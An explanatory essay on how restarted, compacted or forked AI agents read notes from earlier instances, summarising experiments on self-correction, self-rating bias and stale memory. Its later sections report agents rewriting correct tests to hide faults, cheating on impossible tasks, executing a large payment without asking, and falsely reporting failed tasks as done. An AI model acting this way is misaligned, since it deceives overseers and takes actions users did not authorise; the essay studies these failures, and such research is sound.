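# Restarted and copied AI agents as readers of their own old notes

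## What a restart erases and what it keeps

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop to work through a task. It reads files, runs commands, looks at the results and picks its next step. Many tasks take longer than one run can last, so the software around the model ends the run, starts a new one with an empty working memory, and gives it whatever notes the old run wrote. The software can also start several runs side by side from the same notes.

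Programmers now routinely restart and copy AI agents. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes how 16 copies of Claude, Anthropic's language model, wrote a 100,000-line compiler (a program that translates source code into machine instructions) over nearly 2,000 sessions. Each session began in a fresh environment with nothing in memory, so the agent had to work out the state of the project from the project itself, including the progress files that Carlini had told the agents to maintain.

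How a restarted agent reads such notes is an open question. It doesn't remember writing them, so it may judge them as a new reader would. But it is the same model that wrote them, and it may adopt their errors without noticing. The answer depends partly on what a restart removes.

### The parts of an agent

The *weights* are the trained numbers that determine how a model responds to a given text. Every run of a model uses the same weights, and nothing that happens during a run changes them. An agent that spends a week on a problem therefore does not learn from it the way a person does, and whatever it finds out has to exist as text somewhere.

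Most of that text sits in the *context*, which is everything the model has in front of it while it works: its instructions, its own earlier output and the results its tools returned. One run of the model with its own context is an *instance*. Anthropic gives a context limit of one million tokens (word fragments) for its recent models, but recall tends to get worse well before an agent reaches the limit. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* reports that this decline, which engineers call context rot, appears in all models to some degree.

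*Notes* are text that an agent writes for later instances. Mishra-Sharma (2026), in *Long-running Claude for scientific computing*, compares a coding agent's progress file to lab notes and recommends that it list failed approaches and why they failed, because later sessions will otherwise repeat them. One sample entry names a numerical method that failed because the equations were too stiff for it, and the method that replaced it.

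The *record* is the unsummarised log of what the agent saw and did. During a short run it holds much the same text as the context, so the two are easy to confuse, but they differ on long tasks. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a system that keeps the log outside the model's context and only ever adds to it. An agent can fetch slices of the log, such as the events just before a particular action. Many systems offer nothing like this. Even where a log exists, it may not last. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, deletes the transcripts of its helper agents after 30 days by default, according to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*.

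Restarting the agent leaves the files, running programs and tests outside it as they were, including any mess the agent made in them.

### Reset, compaction and two kinds of fork

A *reset* ends an instance and starts a new one with a context that is empty except for whatever notes the software passes on. The new instance, called a *fresh instance*, knows about the earlier work only from what it reads. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long running agents* compares the situation to a software project whose engineers work in shifts, each arriving with no memory of the shift before.

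A fresh instance is not completely empty, because software always loads something. In Claude Code, a fresh helper agent receives its own instructions, a message describing its task, the project's standing instruction files and usually a snapshot of the code. It does not receive the conversation so far, the files the main agent has read, or the main agent's automatic notes. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) includes the caution that being fresh does not make an agent independent. A designer who wants a fresh instance to start with or without particular notes has to arrange that.

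In *compaction*, the software replaces the older parts of a full context with a summary, usually written by the model itself, and the agent continues the same run. According to Anthropic's account of its work on long programming tasks, compaction preserves continuity but doesn't give the agent a clean slate. A reset does, but it relies on the handoff note containing enough for the next agent to pick up the work.

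Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work early as it neared what it took to be its context limit, a habit Anthropic calls "context anxiety". Compaction alone did not fix this, but resets did. Anthropic later stopped using resets with a newer model.

Compaction always loses some detail. *Context engineering* (He, 2026) calls the method "lossy by design". Claude Code turns the conversation into a structured summary, then re-reads the most recently modified files the agent has worked with, up to five. Whoever writes the summary has to choose what to keep before anyone knows what the agent will need, and *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) builds its formal model on this constraint. The loss isn't always permanent, though. In the testing software of Britain's AI Security Institute, compaction changes only the model's input, and the agent keeps the full history (UK AISI, *Compaction* documentation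 page).

A *fork* is one of several copies that run in parallel from the same starting notes. Each copy is a fresh instance, so forking an agent is in effect resetting it several times. A *full-history fork* also receives the whole context of the agent it came from. Bengre and Curme (2026), in *Organizing Context in a Multi-Agent Harness*, recommend the full history for a worker that carries out a repair after the main agent has found the cause, since the worker would otherwise have to rediscover the evidence. They recommend a fresh context for a reviewer. *Second Thought* (2026) uses full-history copies to reason in parallel with a working agent. Each copy inherits the conversation word for word, so nobody has to write a handoff note.

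None of the four operations changes the weights or undoes anything in the outside world. Notes in a file survive all of them, and so does the record if the software stores it. The operations differ in the text the model receives.

| Operation | In the context afterwards | Missing from the context | Who continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset | Instructions and the notes the software hands over | Everything else the earlier instance saw or did | One fresh instance |
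| Compaction | Instructions, a summary, often the latest messages or files | The detail behind the summary | The same run |
| Fork | The same instructions and notes in every copy | The same as after a reset | Several fresh instances |
| Full-history fork | The parent's context plus a new task | Little, unless the software filters the history | One or more copies, beside the parent |

The last row leaves out a complication. In *Sub Agents are Fully Hydrating Parents Context*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, a user who had read the source code of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, reported that its helpers inherit the full history by default, but only after the software strips out reasoning and traces of tool calls. A copy made that way could contain a conclusion without the commands that led to it.

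Papers also use these words differently. In *Quine* (2026), which runs agents as ordinary operating-system processes, a fork inherits its parent's context history, while in *Mosaic* (2026) a fork is a helper with a fresh context. The distinction between reset and compaction isn't always clear either. The compaction prompt in *RECAP* (2026) instructs the model to write a handoff summary "for another agent", although the system then keeps the original task and the most recent step in place. Chu's *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026) uses "compaction" for what is a reset by the definitions above. In its experiments, the software drops the entire history, including the user's original request, and the next instance starts from its standing instructions and the summary.

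### A person with an old notebook

A restarted agent differs from a person rereading an old notebook, because the person still has some memory of writing it, such as that the afternoon was rushed or that one reading looked odd. These memories can help the person notice a mistake, but they can also hide it if the person mainly remembers having been sure. The person cannot discard them on demand to reread the notes without their influence, and cannot split into five readers who all begin at the same line.

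An agent's operator can do both of these things easily and as often as wanted, but the agent lacks the time that the notebook's owner has between writing and rereading. A person returns to a page after learning other things, perhaps after making a similar mistake elsewhere, and reads it somewhat differently. The next instance of a model has the same weights as its predecessor, unless the operator has switched to a newer model. Anthropic's comparison to engineers working in shifts illustrates the missing memory well, but engineers on successive shifts trained in different places and have different blind spots. A fresh instance remembers less of the work than the notebook's owner does, but it has more in common with the writer than a colleague on the next shift would.

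Two instances with the same weights can start from identical text and diverge within a few steps, because models usually choose their words with some randomness. In one of Chu's experiments, a manager approved renaming an item and withdrew the approval two steps later, but the agent's handoff summary still presented the approval as valid, subject to a condition. Chu ran the next instance four times from the same point. It renamed the item in two runs and left it alone in the other two.

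### "The cache is ruled out"

The rest of this discussion uses an invented example. An agent is looking for a bug in an online shop that sometimes shows customers yesterday's price. The cause may be the cache, which stores the server's recent answers so that it doesn't have to work them out again. The agent sets the cache to "off" in the settings file, loads a hundred pages and finds three wrong prices. Since the bug is still there with the cache apparently off, the agent writes in its notes that "the cache is ruled out".

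The test was flawed because this server reads its settings only when it starts, and the agent never restarted it, so the cache was running the whole time. Soon afterwards the context filled up and the software reset the agent.

The next instance has only five words to go on. It can't tell from them whether the agent ran a test or guessed, how many pages it loaded, or whether it had any doubts, and it has no memory of the afternoon to consult. If nothing in the file identifies the writer, the new instance can't even tell whether the line came from an earlier instance or from a human engineer with ten years on the project.

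The agent could still find the problem by comparing the server's start time with the last change to the settings file, which came later. It could also restart the server and reload the pages, which would take a few minutes. If the software kept the record of commands and lets the agent open it, the agent could see that none of them restarted the server. But a careless check could mislead the agent further, because the settings file does have the cache switched off, which seems to agree with the note.

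If the agent's context had been compacted instead, the summary might have included the change of setting and the three wrong prices, or only the verdict. A full-history fork would normally have every command and the reasoning that went wrong. A fuller note, of the sort Mishra-Sharma recommends, would have helped after any of these operations, because someone who read "set the cache to off, loaded 100 pages, three prices still wrong" could ask about the restart.

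Real handoff notes do contain errors, though nobody has a good general figure for how often. Chu studied one narrow type, statements about what the agent may or must do that the record contradicts. In the study's follow-up round on new tasks, two AI readers confirmed invented restrictions in 1.2% of the summaries from one small open-weight model and 2.4% from another. They confirmed false permissions in 0.1% and 1.3%, respectively. These are minimum figures because the readers saw only summaries that a simple program had already flagged. A reader can spot a false permission at once by comparing it with the record. The cache line is harder to catch because nothing in the shop's record contradicts it, so the reader has to notice that a step is missing.

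There is also a good reason to leave the line alone, which is that agents record failed approaches so that later instances won't spend time on them. Re-testing every such entry would defeat the purpose of recording them, though an instance that never re-tests any will inherit every mistake they contain.

Does the new instance notice that something is wrong with the line? If it goes back to the cache, will it repeat the error, given that a model with the same weights will design the test? And if the software starts five copies from these notes and all five leave the cache alone, should the shop count that as five opinions or one?

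## The case that a fresh instance reads like a new person

On one view, an instance that finds "the cache is ruled out" in its notes is better placed to doubt the line than the instance that wrote it. The writer had the flawed test in its context as its own work, and models tend to judge such work leniently. The new instance has the same weights, so it knows just as much about how servers load their settings, but the reset has removed the earlier work from its context.

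The argument rests on how software labels the text it gives a model. Each turn in the context begins with a label that identifies the speaker as the operator, the user, the model itself or a tool returning a result. These labels affect how the model treats the words that follow. If a model is lenient toward its own words because of the label, and not because of a fixed opinion stored in its weights, it could accept a sentence in its own turn and reject the same sentence in someone else's.

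### One mistake under two labels

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested this directly. In one condition, the model continued from a mistake placed in its own turn, as if it had just written it. In the other, the same mistake was in the user's message. In the simplest example, the question was 1 + 1 and the mistake was "The answer is 3." The model ended its turn without a correction when that sentence was in its own turn, but objected and gave the answer as 2 when the sentence was in the user's message.

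The comparison distinguishes a model that lacks the knowledge to correct a mistake from one that has the knowledge but doesn't use it. If a model corrects a mistake in the user's turn but lets the same mistake pass in its own, lack of knowledge can't be the reason.

The errors came from three collections. One has 286 trivial questions with wrong answers, such as that C is the letter after A. Another has 1,313 school word problems with an error planted in the solution, and the last has 448 problems with errors that language models had really made. For each collection, Tsui calculated a "blind spot":

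blind spot = 1 − (share of right final answers with the error in the model's turn ÷ share with the error in the user's turn)

A blind spot of 0 means the label makes no difference, and 1 means the model recovers from some errors in the user's turn but none in its own. On the word problems, Claude Sonnet 4 reached the right answer 97.4% of the time when the error was the user's and 65.5% of the time when it was its own. Its blind spot was therefore 1 − 0.655/0.974, or 0.328, which means it missed about a third of the recoveries it was able to make. Its blind spot was larger on the trivial questions, at 0.572, and difficulty can't be the reason, because it corrected 99.7% of those errors when they came from the user.

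Across 14 open models that don't reason at length before they answer, the blind spot averaged 64.5%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced it by 89.3% on average. This supports the idea that the models already have the ability to correct these errors. It also slightly weakens the case for restarting agents for this reason, because one word removed most of the blind spot with the whole context still in place.

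Tsui traces the blind spot to training data. People who write example answers for training rarely make a mistake halfway through and then fix it, so the data contains few examples of self-correction. In the ordinary training collections that Tsui counted, the median example contained no words such as "Wait", "However" or "Hmm", and at least 95% of examples contained no more than one. In two large collections of text written by reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, the median examples contained 30 and 170 such words. Training a small Llama model further on 5,306 examples from one of these two collections cut its blind spot by 76%.

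There is also some evidence from the models' internal activity. Tsui measured how this activity differed on average between the two conditions in two small models. Shifting a model's activity towards the "user's turn" state made it correct more of the errors in its own turn, even though the text hadn't changed. "Wait" hardly moved the activity in that direction, so it seems to work in a different way.

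However, most of these errors were planted, and changing the label led models to correct only a small share of the mistakes they had made unprompted. Reasoning models also showed little or no blind spot. Qwen3-14B recovered from 11.7% of the errors in its own turn with reasoning off and 84.3% with it on. Most agents today run on reasoning models, so if the argument rested only on the blind spot, a restart would do little to reduce leniency.

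### GPT-5 marks its own patches

*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) also found leniency in reasoning models, on a task closer to what agents do. Models wrote patches (changes to code) for real bugs in open-source software, then rated each patch for correctness on a ten-point scale. Each project's own tests determined whether a patch worked. The model gave its rating in the same turn in which it wrote the patch, in a later turn of the same conversation, or in a new context where the patch appeared in the user's message.

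The measure of success was AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen patch that passes the tests has a higher rating than a randomly chosen patch that fails, with a tie counting as half. Random ratings score 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1. Only the order of the ratings matters, so a model that added two points to every patch would get the same score.

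| Where GPT-5 rated its own patch | AUROC | Pairs in the wrong order, per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| New context, patch in the user's message | 0.99 | about 1 |
| Later turn of the same conversation | 0.92 | about 8 |
| Same turn | 0.89 | about 11 |

The scores fell because GPT-5 raised its ratings of failing patches, where leniency does harm, by more than its ratings of working ones. A general rise in its ratings of its own work wouldn't have lowered the scores.

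The top row is the best evidence for the view. In it, GPT-5 reviews work by a writer with the same weights but has none of the writer's context, which is close to the position of a fresh instance. It sorted the patches almost perfectly, so any leniency from recognising its own style had little effect.

Telling a model that it wrote the code made little difference either. When Khullar and colleagues varied only the stated author of a set of insecure patches, a model's average ratings typically stayed within half a point of each other. The layout of the conversation didn't produce the effect by itself. Claude Sonnet 4 kept an AUROC of 0.99 when rating GPT-5's patches, even in the formats that presented them as Claude's own. In this test, the leniency appeared only when the model had written the patch and the patch appeared in the model's own turn. After a reset, the model's earlier work no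 longer appears in its own turn, so the leniency should disappear, and a line in the notes such as "written by an earlier instance" shouldn't bring it back.

A full-history fork should keep it, because the fork receives the parent's turns labeled as the model's own. That fits Bengre and Curme's advice to give a reviewer a fresh context.

The experiment is a limited model of an agent at work. Each patch was a single piece of work shown with its bug report, and someone had asked for a rating. Khullar and colleagues didn't test long runs or compaction. GPT-5 also dates from August 2025, and several generations of models have appeared since.

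### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Leniency concerns errors the agent has already made. A long context full of errors may also cause new ones, which would give a restart a second advantage.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested models on a deliberately repetitive task. The model has a dictionary that pairs five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. Each turn, it receives a word, looks up the number and adds it to a running total. All but the smallest models got the first step right almost every time, but accuracy fell over later turns.

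The cause could have been the growing length of the context or the mistakes in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's past answers with made-up ones that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. They checked each new total against the one before it, so an old error didn't automatically make the next answer wrong. With an error-free history, very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 were close to perfect at turn 100. Their accuracy fell as the share of errors in the history rose, and using a larger model did not prevent this.

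Sinha and colleagues call this *self-conditioning*. They attribute it to training, which teaches a model to produce the most likely continuation of a text, and a transcript full of wrong sums is likely to continue with another one. They also reviewed annotated failures from three more realistic sets of agent tasks and judged that about 20%, 33% and 48% of the failures looked similar. Those figures are weaker evidence than the controlled test because they depend on a reader's judgement of what caused each failure.

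Gemma 3 12B kept going for longer when it could see only its most recent turns, and the shorter the window, the better it did. A reset is a more drastic way of shortening the history. But shortening works here because the latest total contains everything the model needs for the next step. If that total is already wrong, a short window still includes the error. Similarly, after a restart in the shop's debugging session, the new instance wouldn't see the fifty old mistakes, but it would still read the line about the cache.

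One objection is that reasoning models don't become less accurate after their own mistakes. With reasoning switched on, the Qwen3 models were about as accurate at turn 100 when every previous answer was wrong as when every one was right. Sinha and colleagues suggest that training that rewards a right final answer may weaken the tendency to continue a pattern. They also suggest a second reason, which is that the software removes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model approaches each turn more or less afresh. In the reasoning they inspected, the models didn't refer back to their old answers. If the second reason is right, these models already get a small part of what a reset provides.

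In later work, *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B count records as they arrived, with reasoning off. Partway through, Serval added 10 to the count in one of the model's past answers, and the model carried the error forward in all 20 runs. When a reminder of the true count came before every later message, all 20 runs returned to the right number within two steps. The old weakness is still easy to produce in a small model with reasoning off, but this is weak evidence about current frontier agents.

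Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, tested two newer models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. The agents had to fill in a grid, such as a weekly plan, by looking up the right entry for each square. The researchers froze 319 runs in which an agent had already entered something wrong, then had one of the two models continue from different versions of the history. With the history unchanged, the models got 50% of the next few unfinished squares right. They got 66% right when a truthful message in the user's turn pointed out the error and gave the right entry, and 51% when the message was empty but of the same length. They got only 44% right when the history was rewritten so that the agent seemed to have entered the right value, while the grid still held the wrong one.

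So the contents of the history still matter a good deal to recent models. A correction helped when it came from outside, but the same value did harm when it appeared in the agent's own action. This isn't a clean test of the label, though, because the message also told the model that work remained, while the rewritten history implied that none did. The histories came from other models, so GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 weren't looking at their own mistakes. Pakhomov and colleagues also point out that the studies that found models harder on a user's errors than on their own used models from before long reasoning. Whether the frontier models of late 2026 show any self-conditioning is still an open question.

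### From labels to notes

The software may paste a predecessor's notes into a fresh instance's standing instructions or first user message, or the instance may open the file with a tool and get the text back as a tool result. In every case, the notes are labeled as outside text, not as the instance's own turn. If models are more critical of outside text, a fresh instance will probably read the notes critically, much as a new colleague would.

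That last step is an inference. *Cross-Context Review* (2026), an experiment on review in a fresh session, also treats it as a hypothesis and doesn't measure the blind spot directly. The experiments on labels and patches gave the model a problem with an attempted solution and asked it to answer or judge, but an agent usually opens a progress file to find out what to do next.

Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) ran the closest direct test in *The Self-Correction Illusion*. They planted a wrong claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, in a model's earlier reasoning. In some conditions they also added an exact copy of the claim under an outside label: as a user's message, as the output of a calculator tool, or as a block marked "memory" in the system's instructions. Every condition ended with the same instruction to audit the work. A correction counted only if the model named the claim and rejected it. The table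 gives each model's correction rate on 30 maths problems.

| Model | Claim only in the model's own reasoning | Copy as a tool result | Copy in a memory block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 3% | 87% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 17% | 43% | 70% |
| GPT-4o | 40% | 87% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 53% | 90% | 93% |
| Qwen3-30B (reasoning) | 53% | 53% | 83% |
| gpt-oss-20B (reasoning) | 77% | 80% | 93% |

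At least one outside label produced a statistically significant gain in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and subject, by between 23 and 93 percentage points. The memory block is the label most like an agent's notes, and models readily challenged the claim when it appeared there. The tool results are less encouraging, because many agents open their notes with a tool. Llama almost never challenged the claim when it was presented as tool output, and the two reasoning models gained almost nothing from that label. The tool was a calculator, which may be a special case because both people and models have good reason to trust one.

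None of these readers was a fresh instance, because the original claim stayed in the model's reasoning throughout and the copy showed it to the model a second time. In a follow-up with Qwen2.5 72B, part of the gain came from setting the claim apart with brackets or tags, without a speaker's label. Chen and colleagues also found that models often worked out the right answer without mentioning the wrong claim. That hardly matters for a single question, but it matters for notes, because a wrong claim that one instance works around without comment will still be in the file for the next one.

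The instruction to audit may matter more than any of this. By default, models adopted a wrong claim from outside at most 3.3% of the time, but one sentence telling them to trust it without checking removed that resistance. A typical handoff includes an instruction to read the progress file and carry on from there, but none to trust the file or audit it.

A result from a newer model points the other way. Bronder (2026), in *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?*, starts from almost the same situation as the online shop: one session writes down a guess about a customer, and days later another session retrieves it as what looks like a database record. In the test, Claude Opus 5 had to give the colour code for an item or decline to answer. The model adopted a wrong code in none of 22 usable trials when the code came from an earlier statement in its own turn, but in 14 of 24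 when it came from a record returned by a tool. Adding fields that marked the record as unchecked barely changed the figure (15 of 24). A repeat four days later gave 0 of 24 for the model's own statement and 7 of 24 for the tool record.

Here the outside text was more persuasive. The label may not be the reason, because the task had told the model to retrieve that record. In another experiment that announced the records in advance, the model adopted the wrong code in 60 of 60 trials when it appeared as plain text in the user's turn, and in 57 of 60 when it appeared in a tool result. Bronder also notes that the model had no evidence that the code was wrong, so following the record may have been sensible. In a separate run, the model had a reliable checking tool, used it in all 144 conversations, and never gave a wrong code. All these results come from one artificial task in which checking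 took almost no effort.

False tool results also misled the models in a second experiment by Pakhomov and colleagues, in which agents worked with simulated everyday apps. When a database change had not taken effect, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 finished 45% of tasks if the history contained a truthful failure message and 28% if it contained a false success message.

These results fit together if an outside label makes a model readier to reject a mistake it can see, without making it suspicious of claims in general. Anyone can check 5 × 16 = 96 by doing the multiplication, but an arbitrary colour code or a receipt for a database change looks the same whether it is right or wrong. A fresh instance would probably object to a note with bad arithmetic. "The cache is ruled out" is closer to the colour code. Nothing in it is visibly wrong, so the new instance will find a mistake only if it decides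 to check the server again.

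## The case that a fresh instance inherits the old mistakes

On the opposite view, a new instance probably won't recheck the claim that "the cache is ruled out", and the restart makes rechecking even less likely. This view rests on what the reader shares with the writer and what the note leaves out, and it doesn't assume that models are lenient toward their own work.

### Why the error survives the restart

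The next instance has the same weights as the agent that ran the flawed test. That agent knew how servers load their settings but didn't think of it at the time. The test seemed sound to that agent, and it will probably seem sound to the next instance too. To the extent that copies of one model make the same mistakes, a second reading by a copy adds less than one by a colleague would.

Anthropic saw a related problem when it had one Claude agent test apps that another had built. In early runs, Anthropic watched the tester find real faults, then "talk itself into deciding they weren't a big deal" and approve the work. Using a separate agent wasn't enough to make the testing strict, and Anthropic had to rewrite the tester's instructions several times before its judgements were reasonable. This is evidence that models are lenient toward work by models in general, but it doesn't show that the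 two agents had the same blind spots.

The note adds a second problem because it keeps the conclusion but drops the method and any doubts. *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fisac and colleagues, 2026) describes this loss with a small model. Suppose acting without a check is right in one situation and harmful in every other. A full note records the action and the situation it suits, while a shortened note records only the action. A reader who follows the full note exactly never does harm. A reader who follows the shortened note acts everywhere, so the rate of harmful actions rises from zero to the probability that a new situation is a different one. If three in ten later situations differ, three in ten actions do harm, even though the lesson is still correct where the agent learned it.

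The line about the cache has lost its condition in the same way. The test covered only a server that had not been restarted, but "ruled out" applies to the server in any state.

Finally, the owner of a notebook might remember that a test was hurried and recheck the note, but a new instance has no such memory. This human advantage is easy to exaggerate, though. *Experience Rot* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) mentions research on chess experts who kept looking at a familiar solution while saying they were searching for a better one.

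### Permission to delete a to-do file

Liang and colleagues tested whether harmless work can produce notes that mislead later sessions. They gave each model 20 minor programming chores, such as deleting an old to-do file or revoking an unused access token. The first time the agent asked for confirmation, the user replied with one of six versions of "you don't need to keep asking me." The agent then finished the chore and wrote a note for future sessions. They ran every combination of chore and reply, for a total of 120 sessions per model.

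Fresh instances then received a note and a simulated task with much more at stake. A judge model rated the stakes of the chores at a median of 2 out of 10 and those of the later tasks at a median of 9. In 200 of the 300 later tasks, half about coding and half about everyday life, looking at the details revealed a reason to ask the user before acting. In the other 100, the agent had nobody to ask, but an optional check would have exposed the problem. Liang and colleagues counted an action as unsafe if the agent took it without asking or checking. Every instance also had a standing instruction to be careful with irreversible actions.

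In one case, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had deleted test results and noted that the user didn't want to confirm actions. A later instance had to apply the settings for a $1.2 million payment run, which would send the money to an unverified outside account. It applied them without asking the user first in all 10 runs with the note and in none of the 10 runs without it.

The table shows the share of unsafe actions on the 200 tasks where the instance should have asked a question, averaged over coding and everyday-life tasks. In the middle column, the instance received a transcript of the original chore instead of the note.

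| Model | No memory | Raw transcript | Self-written note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.5% | 33% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.5% | 17% | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 8% | 11% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1% | 16% | 16% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1% | 2% | 5% |

The figures were low without memory, so the same weights were careful until they read the note. The experiment therefore supports the point about lost conditions but provides little evidence about shared blind spots.

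The note did more harm than the transcript partly because the agents had turned a remark about one chore into a rule. A reader of the transcript can see that the user waived confirmation only for a to-do file. Liang and colleagues had a model rate 599 notes on a five-level scale, from permission for one action on one occasion up to general permission for irreversible actions that affect other people. The model rated 93% of the notes as broader than what the user had said, by about two levels on average.

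Broad wording can't be the whole explanation. Notes rated in the lower part of the breadth scale still led to unsafe actions 79% of the time, compared with 86% for the broadest. Transcripts also did as much harm as notes on one kind of task, where the agent had to apply a batch of decisions marked as reviewed, one of them harmful. Sonnet 4.6 acted unsafely about 83% of the time with either. Liang and colleagues don't yet know why, but the result means that an agent can apply a lesson too broadly even when it can see the original conditions.

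Their experiment on software tests is closer to the online shop. Agents first did ten legitimate repairs in which the code was correct and locked but its test was out of date. In their notes, they often recorded the procedure of updating a test whenever it failed, because the code was locked. Fresh instances then faced 50 cases in which the code was broken and the test was right, so the proper response was to leave the test failing and report the fault.

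In 82% of sessions where Sonnet 5 had its own notes, it changed the test so that the test no longer caught the fault. It did this in 3% of sessions with no memory and 1% with the transcripts. One fault gave administrator rights to unknown users. Across the five Claude models, instances with notes hid this fault in 33 of 60 sessions, compared with none of 15 without memory. In one of the sessions with notes, Opus 4.7 noticed the fault and rewrote the correct test anyway.

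A transcript of a repair may be safer because it can include the steps the agent took to find out that the test was out of date. A reader who sees those steps has a reason to repeat them, whereas the rule "update the test" doesn't show that the agent had to find anything out first. This is an inference from the results and doesn't hold equally for every model. Transcripts raised Sonnet 4.6's rate from 11% to 45%, though its notes raised it to 78%.

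Newer models did better in some tests and worse in others. Fable 5, the strongest model tested, hid only 5% of the faults, or 9% excluding the sessions that its safety filter ended. But the notes from the repair sessions also made the models cheat more on ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks whose tests contradict the specification, so an agent can pass only by breaking the rules. Sonnet 4.6's cheating rate rose by 4 percentage points, while the more capable Opus 4.8's rose from 29% to 74%. Fable 5's rose from 18% to 19% over all runs, and from 22% to 34% over the runs it finished.

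These scenarios can't show how often notes mislead agents in ordinary use, because Liang and colleagues deliberately chose tasks to which the notes didn't apply. The notes also weren't false when the agents wrote them. A note with an error could mislead agents less or more often, depending on how easily the reader can see the error.

An operator can't solve the problem with a note that demands strictness, either. When users complained that uncritical feedback had let mistakes through, the agents' notes led later instances to find faults in good work. Opus 4.7 claimed to see a flaw in about 60% of 40 sound arguments, up from about 1% without memory.

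### When the tools change

A note can also become wrong when the world changes. For *Experience Rot*, Xu and colleagues built a small calendar, a task list and a mail service, each in two versions that differed in one detail. For example, the field for an event's participants was named "attendees" in one version of the calendar and "guests" in the other. Some agents completed a task on one version and then received a similar task, either on the same version or, without warning, on the other. Other agents had no earlier task.

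The services accepted requests in the old form and ignored whatever they didn't recognise. An agent that wrote "attendees" to the newer calendar got the usual reply, and the calendar stored an event with no participants.

In some of the tests, the documentation was incomplete. For example, it might give priority as a number from 1 to 4 without specifying whether 1 or 4 was the highest. Agents with valid experience always succeeded in these tests. Agents with out-of-date experience did worse than those with none, succeeding 23% of the time compared with 63%.

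Agents with out-of-date experience often failed even when they could find full documentation with one search. They succeeded in 26% to 49% of tasks, depending on the type of change, while agents without experience succeeded in 88% to 100%. The 49% was for cases where the tool's current definition, already in the context, listed the new field. In 347 of 348 failed runs, the agent told the user that the task was done. One agent noticed that a field was no longer in the definition but used it anyway, reasoning that the tool had accepted it before.

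These headline figures come from agents that continued in the same conversation, where their own earlier turns contained the first task. Xu and colleagues also tested something closer to a restart, in which the agent wrote a memory file and a new session began with that file in its instructions. Here the second task depended on information from the first, so the agent couldn't ignore its notes. Compared with valid experience, out-of-date experience lowered success by 27 percentage points when it came from the memory file and by 53 points when it was in the conversation.

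A restart removed about half of the damage, which gives the new-reader view some support. Agents with notes also searched the documentation more often, in 24% to 34% of runs compared with 2%. But between 60% and 73% of the memory files recorded the old field or value, which misled many of the new sessions.

This seems to conflict with *The Memory Trap*, where notes usually did more harm than transcripts, but the two experiments presented the history differently. Liang and colleagues quoted the transcript in a user's message to a fresh instance, while Xu and colleagues left the history in the agent's own turns. A quoted transcript may be safer than either notes or history in the agent's own turns, because it keeps the detail without presenting the work as the reader's own, but neither experiment compared all three on the same task.

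Success also depended on where the history came from. Researchers often write an agent's history themselves instead of letting the agent gain the experience. When Xu and colleagues wrote an out-of-date history that included a step in which the agent read back the stored result, agents succeeded 88% of the time, compared with 46% when the out-of-date experience came from their own earlier task. The agents given the written history copied the check along with the outdated request. Of these agents, 84% read back their result, compared with 30% of those with their own history. When the written history left out the check, success fell to 58%.

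Experiments with hand-written histories may therefore underestimate the problem, especially if those histories show a careful agent. The result also suggests that a later instance can inherit good habits. From a note that records a method, such as "changed the setting, restarted the server, loaded 100 pages", it might pick up the habit of restarting the server as well as the note's conclusion, although Xu and colleagues tested this only within a conversation.

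A version number and a notice that the service had been updated raised success only from 46% to 50%. A standing instruction to check the documentation before writing lowered it to 29%, because the agents followed it in the first task and almost never in the second. Placing the same instruction beside the new request raised success to 99%, but this barely helped when the documentation lacked the answer. An instruction to read back the result and correct any mismatch raised success from 46% to 91% with full documentation and from 23% to 69% with incomplete documentation, but it more than doubled the number of model calls.

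Of the six models, Qwen3.8-Flash read back every result without being asked and nearly always recovered, while three others never did so when the documentation was complete.

### A project that looks finished

A later session can also go wrong even if nothing it reads is false. Anthropic's November 2025 post on long-running agents describes what happened when Claude Opus 4.5 worked over many sessions on a large web app, such as a copy of claude.ai. Early sessions tried to build too much at once and ran out of context halfway through a feature, which left the next session to guess what had happened. Later in the project, a new instance would see that much of the app existed and declare the job done.

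A fresh instance that has only the results of earlier work to go on can easily assume the work is finished. Working features and a long list of completed tasks are good evidence of progress, but they don't show what is missing. The instance that left a feature half-built may have known it was unfinished, but that knowledge disappeared with its context.

To make unfinished work visible to later sessions, Anthropic had a first session expand the user's request into a list of more than 200 features, each with steps for testing it, and mark them all as failing. Later sessions could change only a feature's status, and only after careful testing. Anthropic told them not to delete or rewrite the tests. It stored the list in JSON, a structured data format, because Claude was less likely to overwrite a JSON file than an ordinary text file. A talk at AI Engineer (2026) pointed out that the format doesn't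 itself prevent destructive edits.

Every new session also followed a start-up routine. The agent confirmed which folder it was in, read the progress file and the log of code changes, and chose the most important unfinished feature. Before working on it, the agent started the app and tried its basic functions. In the copy of claude.ai, it opened a new chat, sent a message and checked for a reply. An agent that skipped these tests could have built a new feature on a broken app and made the fault worse.

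Running the program answers much of the inheritance argument, because it supplies evidence that is in neither the weights nor the notes. If an expected reply doesn't arrive, the agent has to explain why, even if it would have believed the progress file. The quality of the test still matters. Anthropic found that Claude sometimes tested the code and sent requests to the server without noticing that a feature failed for users. Claude did much better when told to operate the app through a browser, though it couldn't see the browser's built-in alert boxes, and features that used them tended to have more bugs. Anthropic's post doesn't include a measured comparison of the two approaches.

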